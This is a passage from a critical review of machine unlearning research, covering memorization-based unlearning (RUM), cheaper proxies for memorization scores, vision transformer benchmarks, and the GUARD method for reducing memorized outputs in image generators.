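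To test the score, Cheng and colleagues used it to pick new forget sets from a collection of questions and answers about fictional authors. Averaged over four unlearning methods, forgetting was 14.1 points worse on the hard set than on the standard one, and 3.3 points better on the easy set. The circuits for easy examples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while those for hard examples relied more on connections near the model's output.

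This is good evidence that circuits can predict difficulty, but weaker evidence against Zhao's account. Zhao's entanglement score already depends on the model, because it uses the model's embeddings. Cheng and colleagues also group Zhao's factors with measures that researchers can observe only after unlearning, but Zhao and colleagues calculated both scores beforehand. The circuit score does require a trial run of unlearning to find its reference examples.

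The two explanations may also overlap. Cheng and colleagues treat an example that keeps a low loss after unlearning as highly memorized, so their hard circuits may partly reflect memorization. A better test would compare examples with similar memorization and entanglement scores but different circuits. If the circuit score still predicted which examples were harder to remove, it would measure something that Zhao's two factors don't cover.

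## Is the method affordable, and does it work on other models?

RUM sorts the forget set by memorization score, and computing exact scores takes far more computation than unlearning is supposed to save. Feldman and Zhang (2020) call direct computation "computationally prohibitive" in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, and instead estimate the scores from many models, each trained on a random part of the data.

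Even the estimate takes much longer to compute than retraining the model. Zhao and Peter Triantafillou (not Eleni) compared the two in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, a paper for the FITML workshop at NeurIPS 2024. Their figures imply that scoring CIFAR-10 takes about 4.7 days, while retraining the ResNet-18 from scratch takes about seven minutes. For CIFAR-100 with the larger ResNet-50, scoring would take nearly eight months and retraining less than two hours. For a single deletion request, it would be faster to retrain. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) lists this computing time among RUM's limitations.

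### Cheaper substitutes for the memorization score

RUM only needs to know which examples are more memorized than others, so a memorization proxy can replace the exact score if it ranks them in roughly the same order. Four of the proxies that Zhao and Triantafillou tested come from watching the model as it trains. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the engineer records a number for every example, then averages the numbers over all epochs:

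- Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
- Maximum confidence is the highest probability that it gives to any label, right or wrong.
- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the labels.
- Binary accuracy is 1 if the model's first choice is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The idea is that models learn typical examples early and unusual ones late. Suppose the model's confidence in an ordinary picture of a cat is 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 over five epochs, which averages 0.90. For a cat in an odd pose, it might be 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95. The final confidence is almost as high, but the average is only 0.38, which suggests that the model had to memorize the second picture.

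The fifth proxy, holdout retraining, works on a finished model. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) as one of five ways to tell whether a dataset represents an example well or the example is an outlier. The engineer trains a copy of the model further on data it has never seen and measures how much its predictions for the original training examples change. For each example, the score is the symmetric KL divergence between the old probabilities p and the new ones q:

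HR = sum over all labels of (p − q) × log(p / q)

With two possible labels, a drop in confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a score of about 0.08, and a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 gives about 0.88. A large change suggests that the model's answer depended on training on that example.

Zhao and Triantafillou used Spearman correlation to compare each proxy's ranking with the ranking by memorization score. A value of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means they are reversed. Either would work for RUM. They also tested loss curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error changes when the picture changes slightly.

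| | CIFAR-10, correlation | CIFAR-10, seconds | CIFAR-100, correlation | CIFAR-100, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.80 | 73 | −0.91 | 509 |
| Maximum confidence | −0.76 | 84 | −0.87 | 549 |
| Entropy | −0.75 | 116 | −0.80 | 734 |
| Binary accuracy | −0.71 | 72 | −0.89 | 441 |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 69 | 0.62 | 209 |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 844 | 0.70 | 15,143 |

Confidence is the closest match on both datasets. But a company that kept no records during training would have to retrain the model to get it, and could then leave out the forget set. Holdout retraining has a weaker correlation but avoids this problem, which may matter more in practice. Computing loss curvature takes about twice as long as retraining the model on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as long on CIFAR-100.

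### Does RUM still help, and does it save time?

Zhao and Triantafillou repeated the RUM experiment with confidence, binary accuracy and holdout retraining as proxies for memorization scores. They used four unlearning algorithms on three pairings of dataset and network, and again built each forget set from equal groups with low, medium and high values. RUM had a higher average ToW than unlearning everything at once in all 36 combinations of proxy, algorithm and dataset, and a higher ToW-MIA in 32 of them. On CIFAR-100 with holdout retraining, for example, RUM raised NegGrad+'s ToW from 0.879 to 0.966, while splitting the forget set at random reduced it to 0.707.

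This is strong evidence that RUM doesn't need exact scores, but weaker evidence about which proxy is best, because each proxy also selected the examples to be forgotten. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model correctly labelled 63% of the examples chosen by holdout retraining, but only 50% of those chosen by confidence. Holdout retraining got better ToW scores there, but its forget set was also easier.

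The saving in time depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ with RUM took 777 seconds and holdout retraining another 209, which is about 15% of the time needed to retrain. On CIFAR-10, the same two steps took 372 and 69 seconds, slightly more than the 431 seconds for retraining. Zhao and Triantafillou describe RUM as much faster than retraining, but their figures leave out the time to compute the proxy. An engineer could reuse the proxy values for several requests, but RUM would still be hard to justify for a model that takes seven minutes to train.

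Other researchers have since treated speed as a weakness of existing methods. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) compares its method, L2UL, with RUM on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, and reports that L2UL keeps the model's performance and runs much faster.

### The advantage fades after many deletions

Removing some examples can change how strongly a model memorizes the rest, so Zhao and Triantafillou also tested repeated requests. They used NegGrad+ to forget 3,000 examples in each of five rounds and recomputed the proxy before choosing the next set. By the end, they had removed a third of the CIFAR-10 training images.

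In the first round on CIFAR-10, NegGrad+ scored 0.901 in ToW with RUM and 0.771 without it. By the fifth round, the score with RUM had barely fallen, to 0.893, but the score without it had risen to 0.890. On Tiny-ImageNet, RUM had fallen behind in ToW-MIA by the fifth round, with 0.576 against 0.672 without it.

Zhao and Triantafillou argue that this happens because each round removes many of the most memorized examples, until the remaining ones are too similar for sorting to help. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every example has the same value and approaches 1 when a few examples account for nearly all of the total. Under RUM it fell from 0.788 to 0.642 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.629 to 0.365 on Tiny-ImageNet.

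That is probably only part of the explanation. Just before the fifth round on CIFAR-10, when RUM's lead had almost gone, the coefficient was still 0.676. Tiny-ImageNet started with a lower coefficient, yet RUM led by 0.100 there. Zhao and Triantafillou also point out that a real company would usually delete a much smaller share of its data, so the advantage should last longer.

### Moving to vision transformers

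All of these experiments used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of an image. Zhao, Iurie Luca and Peter Triantafillou released their benchmark on vision transformers as a preprint in February 2026. It covers three families of model. ViT lets every patch of an image exchange information with every other patch. Swin-T restricts this exchange to small windows and merges patches in stages, so it works more like a convolutional network. Like ViT, DINOv2 lets all patches exchange information, but it was originally trained on unlabelled images.

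The researchers took transformers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN (pictures of house numbers). The retrained model also starts from the ImageNet version. The benchmark therefore tests whether unlearning can remove what a model learned from an example during this further training. Anything the model learned from similar ImageNet photographs stays.

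This head start leaves little to unlearn on an easy dataset. When forget sets were chosen by confidence on CIFAR-10, the retrained ViT-Small labelled 94% of the forget set correctly, compared with 50% for the retrained ResNet-18. Leaving ViT-Small unchanged gave a ToW score of 0.940, slightly higher than the 0.934 for Fine-tune with RUM. CIFAR-100 is a better test because the retrained ViT-Small labelled only about 69% of the forget set correctly.

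Memorization looks broadly similar in transformers and convolutional networks, with many examples scoring near zero and a long tail of highly memorized ones. The proxies also work on both. Across ViT-Small, Swin-Tiny and the two ResNets, the correlation with the memorization score was between −0.79 and −0.91 for confidence and between 0.45 and 0.67 for holdout retraining, which was weakest on ViT-Small.

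The main comparison used CIFAR-100 and holdout retraining, with 3,000 forgotten examples in three equal groups and three runs of each experiment.

| | ToW, all at once | ToW, with RUM | ToW-MIA, all at once | ToW-MIA, with RUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, Fine-tune | 0.807 | 0.855 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| ViT-Small, NegGrad+ | 0.888 | 0.931 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| ViT-Small, SalUn | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.686 | 0.709 |
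| Swin-Tiny, Fine-tune | 0.774 | 0.822 | 0.781 | 0.839 |
| Swin-Tiny, NegGrad+ | 0.851 | 0.975 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Swin-Tiny, SalUn | 0.833 | 0.870 | 0.640 | 0.751 |
| DINOv2-Small, Fine-tune | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.768 | 0.824 |
| DINOv2-Small, NegGrad+ | 0.827 | 0.937 | 0.762 | 0.896 |
| DINOv2-Small, SalUn | 0.736 | 0.831 | 0.662 | 0.840 |

RUM also raised both scores on all three models for LetheViT, a method designed for vision transformers. That makes 12 gains out of 12 in ToW and 11 out of 12 in ToW-MIA. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in eight of the 12 ToW comparisons, so many of the individual gains are uncertain, but RUM likely helps in general because the gains are so consistent. But the comparison has no random-thirds control, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from sorting by memorization.

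The exception is NegGrad+ on ViT-Small, where ToW-MIA fell from 0.845 to 0.838. The difference is far too small to show that RUM did harm. But after RUM, the membership inference attack classified only 28% of the forget set as "not in training", compared with 41% for the retrained model, so traces of the forgotten examples remained despite the good ToW. SalUn had the opposite problem on CIFAR-10 with confidence. The attack classified 52% of the forgotten examples as "not in training", compared with 11% for the retrained model, so SalUn had the worst ToW-MIA on ViT-Small (0.582) despite having the best ToW (0.975).

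Holdout retraining often gave better results than confidence despite its weaker correlation. On Swin-Tiny with CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ with RUM scored 0.975 using holdout retraining and 0.867 using confidence. The forget sets were again different, but here they were about equally hard. The retrained model got roughly 70% right in both, and the unchanged model scored about 0.67. This makes the case for holdout retraining stronger than it was in the workshop paper.

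The benchmark also concludes that NegGrad+ performs better on Swin-Tiny than on the equivalent ResNet. It gives the ResNet-50 a ToW of 0.866 for CIFAR-100 with holdout retraining, but the workshop paper gives 0.966 for what appears to be the same experiment. Against the higher figure, Swin-Tiny leads by only 0.009, well within the margin of error.

### Why different methods suit ViT and Swin-T

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou conclude that fine-tuning methods suit ViT, while methods that increase error on the forget set, such as NegGrad+, suit Swin-T. They suggest that ViT's global attention spreads the influence of an example across many weights, so a targeted change is more likely to miss some of it or damage something else. Swin-T's local windows may keep the influence more concentrated. Swin-T also memorized more on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 0.17 against 0.09 for ViT, so an aggressive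 method has more to remove.

The explanation is plausible but untested, since the two families also differ in other ways. The results also support only part of the conclusion. NegGrad+ beat Fine-tune on both scores on Swin-Tiny, but on ViT-Small with CIFAR-100, Fine-tune was better only on ToW-MIA. An engineer who cared mainly about accuracy would therefore choose NegGrad+ for either model.

### Repeated requests and larger images

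To test continual unlearning on transformers, the researchers split the 3,000 examples into five requests of 600 and recomputed holdout retraining each time. On CIFAR-100, the ToW of NegGrad+ with RUM fell from 0.891 to 0.851 on ViT-Small and from 0.906 to 0.870 on Swin-Tiny. In a ten-step test, ToW started at 0.947 on both models and ended at 0.923 on ViT-Small and 0.921 on Swin-Tiny.

The researchers see little or no accumulated damage in these results. Both scores ended lower than they began on both models in both CIFAR-100 tests, so there may be a slow decline, but three runs are too few to tell, and one ToW-MIA result in the ten-step test has a confidence interval of plus or minus 0.244. The five-step test removed only 6 or 7% of the training data, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that RUM's advantage fades after much larger deletions.

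Another experiment tested bigger models on ImageNet images. The models had already seen ImageNet's training images, so the researchers used its 50,000 validation images, forgetting 3,000 and treating the other 47,000 as both retain and test data. On three models with 49 to 88 million weights, NegGrad+ scored between 0.819 and 0.842, and SalUn between 0.743 and 0.773. The images are more varied than those in CIFAR-100, but the set is no larger than CIFAR-100's training set. The version of ToW used here has only two parts, one for the forget set and one for everything else, so it doesn't measure whether unlearning made the model worse on images it had never seen.

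### A different approach for image generators

Zhao's newest paper moves from classification to image generation. In *You Don't Need All That Attention* (ICML 2026), Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou try to stop image generators from reproducing pictures they were trained on. They argue that unlearning by fine-tuning takes too much computation and often fails to remove the information reliably. Their method, GUARD, changes how the model generates an image without changing its weights.

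A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, using a prediction of what the noise is. It normally makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt. GUARD adds a third:

prediction used = U + s × (A − U) − r × (P − U)

U is the prediction without a prompt, P is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and A is a prediction with the same prompt in which the model gives less attention to certain words or markers. The numbers s and r set how strongly the process moves towards A and away from P. GUARD weakens the parts of the prompt that receive unusually high attention, because these tend to trigger the copying.

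Zhao and colleagues tested GUARD on prompts that made two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, closely reproduce training images. The table gives the similarity between generated and original images, and lower is better. "Template" copies keep most of the original but vary in some details.

| | No protection | Best earlier method | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, near-exact copies | 0.875 | 0.113 | 0.079 |
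| Version 1.4, template copies | 0.776 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| Version 2.0, template copies | 0.735 | 0.260 | 0.193 |

GUARD did best in two of the three settings. Like the earlier methods, it produced images that matched their prompts less well than the unprotected model's did. On version 1.4, each image took about 11 seconds to generate instead of 7.6.

A company could use GUARD to reduce copying without retraining its model, but this wouldn't meet the standard for unlearning in Zhao's earlier papers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD erases nothing, so someone with access to the weights could still recover the memorized images. Zhao names language models as a research interest but does not appear to have published any experiments on them.
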